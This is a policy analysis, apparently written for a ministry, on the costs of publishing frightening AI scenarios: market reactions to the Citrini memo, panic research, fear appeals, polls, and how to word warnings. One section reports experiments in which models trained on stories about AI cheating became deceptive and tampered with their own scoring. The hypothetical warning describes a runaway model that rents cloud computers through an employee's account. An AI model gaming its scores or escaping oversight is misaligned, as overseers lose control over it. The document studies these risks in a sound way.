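Other news besides the memo may have moved markets that Monday. On Friday, after a Supreme Court ruling, President Trump had announced temporary tariffs of 10 percent, and on Saturday he raised them to 15 percent, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). On Monday morning Anthropic published a blog post about using its Claude Code tool to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that banks, insurers and governments run on IBM's mainframes. IBM's shares fell 13 percent, their worst day since October 2000, according to Daily Sabah's *IBM shares slump most since 2000 amid Anthropic AI tool shock* (2026). The Edge Singapore reports that the writer Nassim Taleb warned investors the same day to expect bankruptcies among software companies.

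The timing is slight evidence that the memo contributed to the fall. Sosnick (2026) noted in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that share futures fell overnight, but the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly. It then dropped as fears about AI hit software companies and spread to financial ones. Investors had known about the tariffs since Saturday, so tariffs alone are a poor explanation for a fall that began after the market opened. Investors could also have read the memo on Sunday, but it was still spreading on Monday.

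The pattern of losses is better evidence of the memo's effect. DoorDash and American Express each fell by at least 6 percent, and the booking site Expedia fell by 7 percent. The memo singled out food delivery, credit cards and holiday booking, while a tariff or a COBOL tool gave investors little reason to sell those stocks in particular. But DoorDash had missed profit forecasts five days earlier, which may explain part of its fall.

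The causes are much harder to separate for other companies. KKR and Blackstone, which manage private loans, fell by at least 6 percent, but *Stock Market Update* points to bad news the week before from a similar firm, Blue Owl. Software shares had been falling for months. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), earlier Anthropic launches had also set off sell-offs, including one in cybersecurity shares such as CrowdStrike, which lost another 10 percent on Monday.

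IBM's fall has the clearest alternative explanation, and it was also part of a longer decline. *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* (Vlastelica, 2026) put IBM's loss for February at 27 percent, which means the shares had already fallen about 16 percent before that day. The Dow weights companies by share price, so a $1 change in any member's price moves the index by about six points. IBM's drop of $33.78 therefore accounts for roughly 200 of the 822 points the Dow lost, or about a quarter. The broader S&P 500 fell by only 1 percent.

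Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The memo was only part of the cause. It probably took several percent off delivery, card and travel shares for a day and encouraged a sell-off in software shares that was already under way, but nobody can say how much of the 822-point fall it caused.

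### Whether prices recovered

The market as a whole recovered almost immediately. *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (Rennison, 2026) gives Tuesday's gains for the index and a few companies, and the last column is calculated from the two daily changes.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Compared with Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.0% | +0.8% | −0.2% |
| Expedia | −7% | +5% | −2% |
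| Datadog (software) | −11% | +1.5% | −10% |
| IBM | −13% | +3% | −11% |

Expedia, which fell mostly because of the memo's story, recovered about two thirds of its loss in a day. The technology companies, which had other problems, recovered much less. IBM, which had fallen from $257 to $223, was at $285 by June 5, according to MarketBeat (2026).

DoorDash's shares did worse. One of its directors sold shares at about $209 on February 2 and at $150 on April 2, according to MarketBeat's *DoorDash (NASDAQ:DASH) Director Sells $3,214,950.00 in Stock*. On November 5 the shares opened at about $191 and then fell to about $172, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DoorDash Sheds About $7 Billion in Market Value in One Session* (2026). The main indexes were above their February 23 levels at the time. A memo is unlikely to hold down a share price for eight months, so the weak profits are a more likely reason.

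Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion, but an index falling by 1 percent and recovering on Tuesday is much less serious than people fleeing their homes. A fall in share prices is also not in itself a loss to society, because when someone sold Expedia cheaply on Monday, the buyer gained on Tuesday. Real damage would come if companies couldn't raise money for good projects, or if savers sold in fright and never bought back.

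### How a scenario changes its own subject

A published forecast or scenario can change the events it describes. This is called reflexivity, and Sarma and colleagues raise it in their RAND review as a problem with forecasts of AGI. If respected people announce that AGI is three years away, investors may fund it and engineers may move to work on it, which would bring it closer. A forecast can also frighten a government into preventing what it describes.

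This can happen even if readers don't believe the scenario. An investor who thought the Citrini memo was nonsense still had a reason to sell DoorDash on Monday morning if other investors seemed likely to sell it by the afternoon. The label in the preface stated what the authors believed, but it gave little protection because traders care about what other traders will do.

The memo could have brought about the scenario it described only if lenders had charged software companies more for months, those companies had then cut staff, and the staff had cut their spending. Tuesday's rebound suggests that the first step did not happen. Shah told Bloomberg that governments should consider taxing windfall gains from AI to soften job losses. If the memo prompted them to do so, it could help prevent the scenario. Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* also quotes his admission that the market's reaction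 "was definitely larger than we expected".

If two professional investors misjudged the reaction to the Citrini memo, a ministry should not trust its own guess. A government scenario could move prices more than Citrini's did, because readers may suspect that officials know something they can't say. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, made news on Tuesday merely by disagreeing with the memo, which he said he had not read "deeply". A ministry that publishes the story of the runaway model should therefore invent the names of the laboratory and the cloud providers. It could also print the scenario's estimated probability on the first page and release the story while markets are closed, though the timing alone is not much of a safeguard, since Citrini published at a weekend.

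### Distraction from present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both. Caring about both is ethically reasonable, but that doesn't settle whether people can attend to both in practice.

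Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Their three experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read news headlines about AI's possible catastrophic effects, its present harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about present harms than about extinction.

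This is good evidence against the idea that fear of one danger makes a person worry less about another. But a ministry with 12 staff can't do more work on every danger, even if people can worry more about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

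*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that talk of extinction is a harmful distraction only if it shifts political attention to the future at the expense of present problems. The paper finds this charge largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction. A critic could reply that interest in all aspects of AI was growing over those years, and that present harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction.

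Counting staff hours and grants before and after a burst of warnings would be a better test than counting newspaper articles. Given RAND's point about opportunity costs, some trade-off must exist, but its size depends partly on what the ministry funds. An investigator who can trace payments from a stolen identity is useful against both ordinary fraud and a runaway model, so hiring one involves less of a trade-off than hiring a specialist in superintelligence.

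### Hasty laws and favoured companies

Frightened legislators may pass a law before anyone has thought it through, and governments are slow to give up the powers that such laws create. The usual example is the Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The government later used one section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until Congress ended the practice in 2015.

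But Congress was reacting to an attack, not a scenario. Warnings alone have produced law slowly. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force, and in the United States the executives in Curi's article assumed that regulation couldn't pass until something terrible had happened. Governments seem to pass hasty laws mostly when a disaster happens and they have no draft ready. If so, a pessimistic scenario that leads somebody to write the draft early makes hasty law less likely.

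Alarm can produce a bad draft, such as a one-hour shutdown law that officials could easily misuse. Nobody is likely to insist on safeguards during a blackout, but a drafter who isn't in a hurry can require a judge's approval, make the power expire after three years unless parliament renews it, and have an outside body publish every use of it.

The other complaint is that alarm leads to rules that suit the largest companies, because start-ups find compliance costs harder to bear. But the companies have behaved less consistently than the complaint implies. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. A company that wanted licences as a barrier against competitors would be unlikely to have changed its mind once it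 was ahead. Large companies may like regulation in general but dislike most particular rules, in which case their influence would lead to weak laws more than anti-competitive ones.

### Arms races

Readers of a warning about a dangerous weapon also learn that the weapon may work. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American effort, which produced a bomb in 1945, while Germany never came close to building one. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The "missile gap" turned out to favour the Americans, but by then fear of it had helped to justify a large American build-up.

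Both warnings were reasonable given what people knew, and ignoring the first would have been reckless if Germany had been closer. They show only that a pessimistic estimate of a rival can speed up one's own programme, even when the rival is behind.

The closest thing to direct evidence about AI is a 2023 social media post in which Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic writers, with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind to get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to found OpenAI. The post was partly a tease, and these companies might have appeared anyway. But if Altman was right, Yudkowsky helped to advance work that he wanted to stop.

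Whether a scenario encourages a race probably depends on how it presents the rival. An official who finishes *AI 2027* could conclude that the United States should slow down, or that slowing down is too risky with DeepCent two months behind. The scenario's second ending and the full follow-up plan for a joint slowdown at least give that official something to propose besides going faster. A ministry can do the same in its own scenarios by portraying the foreign government as also worried and possibly willing to talk. It should also record how much it knows about the rival's progress, because the missile gap began with guesses that came to be treated as facts.

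### Warnings that suit the speaker

Critics conclude that AI companies' warnings are advertising, because a frightening warning makes a product sound powerful. Claims about an AI's abilities can move a lot of money, as in the COBOL episode, when a single blog post helped wipe about $30 billion off IBM's value. But that post was an ordinary advertisement for a useful product. Nobody seems to have measured whether warnings of danger also attract investors. Such warnings have an obvious drawback as marketing, since they can alarm customers and regulators.

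Investors who write scenarios also have interests. Van Geelen is known for the performance of an investment portfolio, Shah is chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, and Citadel Securities makes its money from trading. These interests don't show that anyone wrote in bad faith, and they don't make the memo's argument any stronger or weaker. But when a scenario names companies, readers should be able to find out whether its authors stand to gain if those companies lose value.

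When an AI company warns of a danger, it is more useful to look at what the company does or asks for next than to guess at its motives. A laboratory that accepts outside testing or delays a release has given something up, while one that asks for a government contract has not. Outside testers can often check whether a model has the dangerous ability without judging the company's motives.

### Frightening stories as training data

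Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including many stories about AI turning on people. A model might learn from these stories that this is how an AI is supposed to behave. If so, anyone who publishes a vivid account of a model escaping to rented computers adds slightly to the risk that future models will behave this way.

Researchers at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in January 2025. They generated two sets of documents about their model, Claude. In one set, Claude tended to cheat on its training tasks to get a higher score, and in the other it did not. The documents discussed cheating without giving examples to copy. Models trained further on the first set became more inclined to flatter and deceive, and some tried to tamper with their own scoring. The worst of this behaviour disappeared after training similar to that usually used for commercial products.

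In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and varied how much of the training text was about AI behaving badly or well. Extra synthetic documents about badly behaved AI notably increased bad behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened these differences but did not remove them.

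Only this charge is supported by a controlled experiment. The experiment shows that descriptions of AI in training data can affect how a model behaves, at least for small models and on the researchers' tests, but not how much any real scenario contributes. The researchers deliberately raised the share of such documents, while a ministry's report would be a few thousand words among trillions, alongside decades of films and novels about AI.

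Companies can also address the problem without anyone withholding scenarios, because they choose their models' training data. They can leave out a scenario or add accounts of AI behaving well, and the fall from 45 to 9 percent came from adding text. A ministry could help by publishing its scenarios with a standard marker for files that companies should exclude from training. Its favourable scenario, in which the model stays where it should and the alarm works, may even be useful as training data.

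### Distress and violence

Some critics also blame AI warnings for despair, or for threats against people who build AI. An individual case can't establish this, because a person in distress may fixate on whatever frightening subject is in the news, and someone who attacks a company may have several reasons. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not illness or violence. To show a link, researchers would have to compare people who had seen the warnings with similar people who had not, and follow both groups over time.

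### What reassurance costs

Officials who worry about the harm alarm can do may say nothing, or say that everything is under control. Britain tried this with BSE, or mad cow disease. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people, and it has killed 178 people in Britain. The official inquiry found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but that it had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction and its campaign of reassurance was a mistake.

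Financial officials have made the same error. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the trouble in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. Waller's comment about the Citrini memo, "I don't think that is going to happen", may well prove more accurate. But a reassurance is also a forecast, and the evidence for it should get the same scrutiny as the evidence for a warning.

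Silence does particular harm with AI because so much of the evidence is inside companies. The engineers who first see a model behaving strangely are more likely to report it if somebody has publicly described that behaviour and said whom to call. If governments treat every warning as alarmism, those engineers will learn to wait until they are certain, by which time, in the runaway scenario, copies of the model have already reached three countries.

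### Which costs have the best evidence

This ranking runs from the best-supported cost to the least supported. The market losses rank above the training experiments because they happened outside a laboratory, although the experiments are better science.

| Alleged cost | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Losses for companies in a scenario | Delivery, card and travel shares after the Citrini memo | One case, on a day of other bad news |
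| Worse behaviour by AI models | Controlled training experiments | Small models and an artificial mix of text |
| Faster arms races | The atomic bomb and the missile gap | Few cases, and the rivals had other reasons to compete |
| Hasty law and lasting powers | The Patriot Act | It followed an attack |
| Rules that favour large companies | A plausible mechanism and active lobbying | The companies also resist strict rules |
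| Publicity for AI companies | A plausible motive | Nobody has measured the benefit |
| Neglect of present harms | Critics' accounts of official priorities | Experiments found no such effect on individuals |
| Distress and violence | Individual cases at most | No comparison with people who missed the warnings |

Ranking these harms by how severe they could be would give a very different order. In the best-documented case, some shareholders lost money one Monday. An arms race in AI could be a catastrophe, but the evidence that scenarios would speed one up consists of a few episodes from the last century and a social media post. A ministry with time to guard against only one of these harms should probably choose the arms race and work on how its scenario portrays the other side.

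## How people respond to warnings

Since the early 1950s, sociologists have studied how people behave in disasters, and they have found much less panic than officials expect. More often, people believe a warning and carry on as before. Even so, officials who hold back a frightening scenario often say that publishing it would cause panic.

### What disaster researchers found

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, defined panic as flight in which frightened people lose self-control and stop caring about anyone else. After interviewing survivors, he concluded that people panic only in unusual conditions, when they believe that they are about to be trapped, that they can do nothing about it and that nobody will help them. Most survivors had looked for their families, helped strangers and left in fairly good order.

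Later cases fit this picture. Federal investigators estimated that on September 11, 2001, 99 percent of the people below the floors the planes hit got out of the World Trade Center. After 11 people died in a crush outside a rock concert in Cincinnati in 1979, newspapers blamed a stampede. The sociologist Norris Johnson read the statements survivors had given the police and found mostly accounts of people trying to help one another in a crowd too dense to move.

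Survivors have some reason to remember behaving well, and the finding that panic is rare partly reflects Quarantelli's narrow definition of it. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people in all. About 144,000 people left. They drove away calmly, so Quarantelli would not have called it panic, but an emergency planner who had expected a few thousand cars would still have been unprepared for the traffic.

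In 2008 Lee Clarke and Caron Chess used the term "elite panic" for a related problem among people in charge. Officials may expect the public to panic, may cause a panic, or may panic themselves. Expecting a panic can do harm even if none happens, because officials then withhold facts that people need. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government had computer forecasts of where the radiation would spread but did not publish them. People from the town of Namie spent several nights in a district in the path of the radiation. An adviser to the prime minister later said that officials had feared a panic.

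A ministry could make the same mistake if an AI model escaped human control. Hiding the escape for two weeks to keep the public calm would also hide it from the cloud engineers who could look for copies of the model.

### The Martian broadcast

The most famous example of a panic, the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play, may not have been a panic. When Krugman compared the Citrini memo with the play, he wrote that thousands of Americans had packed churches, fled their homes and jammed telephone switchboards.

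Much of the evidence that the 1938 radio play "The War of the Worlds" caused panic comes from a 1940 study by the psychologist Hadley Cantril. He estimated that 6 million people heard the play, that 28 percent of them took it for news, and that 70 percent of those were frightened or disturbed, or about 1.2 million people. Cantril relied on a survey taken six weeks later, after newspapers had covered the supposed panic heavily. His estimate also includes people who were disturbed but did not flee.

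The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow think that newspapers exaggerated the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, partly to discredit radio, which was taking their advertising. They cite a ratings company's telephone survey of 5,000 households that night. Only 2 percent of those who answered were listening to Welles, and none said they were listening to news. The survey would have missed families who had already fled, but there were probably few of them. Most likely, some listeners were frightened, but very few did anything drastic.

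The jammed switchboards are also weak evidence of panic, since calling the police or a newspaper is a sensible way to check a report of a Martian landing. A ministry that publishes a scenario should expect such calls and have people ready to answer them.

In 1949, a radio station in Quito, Ecuador, broadcast a version of *The War of the Worlds*. When listeners learned that the invasion was fiction, a crowd angry about the deception burned down the building that housed the station, and several people died. That anger is a good reason to label a scenario clearly, even one that is unlikely to cause panic.

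### Where the finding may not carry over

Quarantelli studied people in physical danger, who mostly gain by staying calm and cooperating, but in a bank run the people who withdraw first do best. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Most of that money was above the deposit insurance limit, so each customer had good reason to hurry, and their combined withdrawals caused the already weak bank to fail.

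A warning about a shortage can help cause one by prompting people to stock up. In September 2021, after news that a lack of lorry drivers had closed a few British petrol stations, motorists filled their tanks even though ministers had told everyone to buy petrol as normal. Within days, up to two thirds of independent stations had run out. Similarly, a scenario in which AI agents cancel pharmacies' insulin orders could give readers who use insulin a reason to stock up, and pharmacies might then run out even if no AI agent had cancelled an order.

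Social media may make such rushes faster, because people can see thousands of others reacting and can move money from the same phone. Unlike people in a burning building, who can look at the fire, readers of an alarming post can often check it only against other people's reactions.

### When fear is useful

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants, and found a small but real average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (*d* = 0.29). The *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of scores. At 0.29, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

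An earlier meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000), covering about 100 studies, also found small effects, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.15 between the strength of the fear appeal and people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Witte's theory is that people who feel threatened then consider whether they can do anything about it. They deal with the danger if they think they can, and otherwise they deal with their fear, for example by deciding that the danger is exaggerated. In the meta-analysis, people reacted most defensively to messages that were very frightening and offered little they could do.

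Warnings worked better with advice in both reviews. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that told people they could act effectively had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages that didn't. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) found a sharper difference. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and the advice and then measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, describing a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act (*d* = 0.31). Six studies are too few to prove that fear without advice is useless, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

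People are more likely to act on a warning when it comes with specific advice. In the 1960s Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. About 3 percent of the students who got only a booklet went for an injection, compared with about 28 percent of those who also got a map showing the health centre and help with planning when to go. The more frightening booklet worked no better than the milder one, but none of the students who got the map without a frightening booklet went.

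Most of these experiments concern smoking, sunburn, vaccination and other dangers that a person can reduce alone. The dangers of AI are harder for one person to reduce. In the Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ron Theusch, a truck driver who expects to be replaced by self-driving trucks, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A warning about this kind of danger has to reach someone who can act on it, such as a legislator, a hospital manager or an engineer, and tell that person what to do.

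### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade.

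The post had over 25 million views within three days, according to Science and Culture, an opinion site. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people, and thought this one differed in its reach and the political mood. Fortune (2026) noted that most earlier criticism of this kind had targeted OpenAI, while Anthropic had presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. The post probably also spread further because current employees agreed with the person who was leaving.

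As a fear appeal, the warning conveyed severity well but was weak in nearly every other respect. When people asked how AI would kill everyone, Coxon suggested a new virus or an attack on critical infrastructure. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* quotes a later post in which Coxon admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Hubinger gave an estimate but no calculation. The Rundown AI reported two details that reached fewer people: Hubinger considered today's models low-risk and saw the danger in AI that improves itself, and Coxon had asked for a coordinated slowdown, perhaps including a temporary ban on improving models. Coxon's request was specific, but only governments and companies can carry it out.

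Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that weekend calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and a slower pace in both the United States and China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported it. President Trump rejected a slowdown because it might give China the lead, and called warnings about AI a "hoax". The investor Azeem Azhar proposed a way to check whether Anthropic was being honest. If it was, he wrote in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE, the risk should appear in the documents for its planned share sale. Anthropic soon mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a regulatory filing. This is only weak evidence against the hoax charge, because lawyers put almost every imaginable risk into such filings.

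### Prudence or alarm

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media, advised readers to keep saving for retirement. He thought warnings that AI could cause extinction should lead to "anxiety and regulation", not bunkers. He found them vague about how extinction would happen and noted that the AI companies were preparing to sell shares. He would prefer warnings about bioweapons and cyberattacks, and would like an international body to do for AI what central banks do for finance.

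Bremmer's point about vagueness is a good one, as Coxon more or less conceded, but some of his other arguments fail. He objected that current AI is not better than most people at most tasks, but Hubinger's estimate was about the next ten years. Past panics over printing and television show that people sometimes fear new technology too much, but they don't show whether people fear AI too much.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus rebuked the television presenter Anderson Cooper: "AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030." He added that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent also thinks it probably won't happen, so Marcus and Hubinger disagree less than their posts suggest. Marcus thought some actions were constructive, including Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter to Altman demanding answers about the Hugging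 Face break-in and the group Protect Democracy's lawsuit against the government to find out how it evaluates AI.

A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argued that the break-ins by AI models came from flaws in engineering and oversight that companies know how to fix. It correctly said that experts do not agree that extinction is likely, but they do not agree that it is unlikely either. Most usefully, it recommended that Congress clarify who is liable for harm, pay for testing and require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and incidents confidentially. It also recommended that the executive branch share information with allies and help defend critical infrastructure.

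Senators Chris Van Hollen and Bernie Sanders thought the alarm was warranted. Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Sanders, who shared a platform with Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel".

Both camps asked for outside testing and binding rules, so Congress could have passed a law on testing without deciding who was right about extinction. Voters might not have minded such a law. In message tests that the research firm Engagious (2026) had run shortly before, respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

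By mid-October, six companies had signed a White House accord, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The resignation may have sped up the accord, but the summer's break-ins had already put pressure on the companies.

### What the polls show

A panic caused by the warnings should show up in polls that asked the same question before and after them. Pollsters asked only a few such questions, and the answers barely changed. In mid-March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). The figure was 53 percent in the Quinnipiac poll published on September 30 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

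The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share of Americans who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent by September 20. That rise could be due to chance, because the later poll had 1,277 respondents and the August poll about as many, and samples of that size can differ by nearly four points. Most people had noticed the news, since 69 percent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

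Opinion was already negative, so concern had less room to jump. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June, the same as in 2023. Support for regulation was also already high. In the spring, 75 percent told YouGov (2026) that they wanted more regulation, while only 23 percent described themselves as scared.

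Other polls produced more dramatic headlines, but their figures depend heavily on wording. The table includes a Politico survey, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and an October survey by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Source | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
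| The Blaze | Significant risk, or near certainty, that AI will destroy humanity | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| The Blaze | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% |

A little over a third of Americans choose the strong answers, and including the milder ones roughly doubles the total. Anyone who quotes these polls should say which answers they are counting. People worry more about some other risks than about extinction. In the October survey, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65 percent saw a high risk to jobs.

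The larger change over several years is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. The September warnings can't explain much of a three-year trend, but they may have added to it. Engagious had found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

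Worry can also fade. According to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending humanity fell from 46 percent in YouGov's April 2023 survey to 36 percent at the end of 2024.

In a September poll by Opinium, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had only cut down. The poll is limited evidence that the warnings caused the change, because people are poor judges of why they do things. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) had also already found in July that 42 percent were limiting their use, mostly over privacy and security. Half of Britons still used AI every week that autumn, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Using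 a chatbot less does nothing about runaway models, but it was one of the few things an ordinary reader could do.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a more typical reaction, in which someone reads that AI may kill everyone, mentions it to people nearby, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email.

### Wording a scenario for the public

A published scenario should state its purpose and probability on the first page. A disclaimer like Citrini's, which says the scenario isn't a prediction, leaves readers to guess how likely the events are. It's better to give a range of probabilities, say whose estimates it covers, and admit if they are personal judgments. As in any forecast, the event also needs a definition and a deadline.

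The text should then explain step by step how the outcome would come about, so that specialists can identify which step would fail. This detail will make the scenario seem more likely than it is, which is another reason to print the probability beside it. Instructions that would help an attacker should go in a private annex.

Every action needs a named person or organisation to carry it out, preferably with a date. This rule has the best experimental support, though mostly from health campaigns. If the general public doesn't need to do anything, the scenario should make that clear, since people who get no advice may take steps of their own, such as emptying a bank account.

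Authors should also say what would change their minds. This rule has less evidence behind it, but it lets sceptics argue about facts instead of motives and makes a false alarm less embarrassing to correct. A RAND report described by Gulf News did this well. The researchers judged that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, and said this could change if governments built AI into the chain of decisions.

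When publication could do harm, the ministry should brief the exposed institutions first. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, and a bank or hospital could use a few weeks to prepare in the same way. The ministry should set the publication date before the first briefing. Otherwise, the institutions may keep asking for more time, and the scenario may never be published. It should also brief competing institutions at the same time and keep a list of who knows, because somebody could trade shares on the information.

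The choice of spokesperson also matters. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a ministry would do better to have a hospital manager or a cloud engineer speak at the press conference than an AI chief executive.

Here is an invented warning of the usual kind:

> AI systems could escape human control at any moment. Experts fear this may happen soon, with catastrophic consequences for every family in the country. We must act before it is too late.

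It gives no probability, mechanism or deadline, and "we" could be anybody. A ministry that followed the rules might write this instead (the figures are also invented):

> This scenario is meant to help AI companies, cloud providers and hospitals prepare. We do not expect it to happen. Our six advisers' personal estimates of the chance that an AI model will copy itself out of a company's network and run elsewhere for a week, before the end of 2028, range from 2 to 25 percent. In the scenario, a model uses an employee's account to rent computers, and nobody notices because the bills are paid on time. AI companies should check their cloud accounts every day and report any machine they can't explain to our duty desk within 24 hours. Cloud providers should give the desk a telephone number that someone answers at night. By March, hospitals should test whether they can treat patients for three days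 without cloud records. Members of the public do not need to do anything now. We will raise our estimate if a model completes every step in the scenario in a test, and lower it if independent testers find that the best models repeatedly fail at one of them.

The second version is much longer and would not get 25 million views. But the ministry most needs to reach the people who run cloud accounts and hospitals, and they could start acting on it the same afternoon.

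Nobody seems to have tested these rules together on a warning about AI. A ministry could test them before publishing a warning by showing each version of it to a few hundred randomly chosen people, including some hospital managers and engineers. A week later, it could ask them how likely they think the event is, what they were supposed to do and whether they have done it.

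## Judging a warning afterwards

Suppose the ministry publishes its warning about runaway AI models, and 2028 ends without an escape. A newspaper calls the ministry alarmist, and the minister replies that the preparations worked. The lack of an escape is weak evidence for either claim, because all six advisers had thought it the more likely outcome, putting the chance of an escape between 2 and 25 percent.

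An official who initially thought the 2 percent adviser and the 25 percent adviser were equally likely to be right should now lean slightly towards the first. A quiet outcome had a 98 percent chance if the first adviser was right and a 75 percent chance if the second was. The official's confidence in the second adviser should therefore fall from 50 percent to 75/(75 + 98), or about 43 percent. After two more quiet periods of the same length, it would still be 31 percent.

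### Four ways for nothing to happen

When a predicted danger doesn't appear, forecasters may have exaggerated it, preparation may have averted it, people may have been lucky, or it may still be coming. Successful preparation makes a danger look as if it was never real, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Taxpayers can see what the preparation cost but not the disaster it prevented. People whose predictions failed can also use the paradox as an excuse, so a claim that a warning prevented a disaster needs as much evidence as the warning itself did.

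The third column of this table is invented.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | In the runaway model case |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | Places that prepared less did just as well | Companies that ignored the advice had no escapes, and models kept failing the same step in tests |
| Averted | Places that prepared less suffered more, or repairers found serious faults | Daily account checks caught two sets of copies within hours |
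| Delayed | The conditions for the danger keep building up | Models could complete six of the ten steps in 2027 and eight in 2028 |
| Luck | Near misses that no safeguard stopped | A model escaped, but its machines shut down because an employee's payment card had expired |

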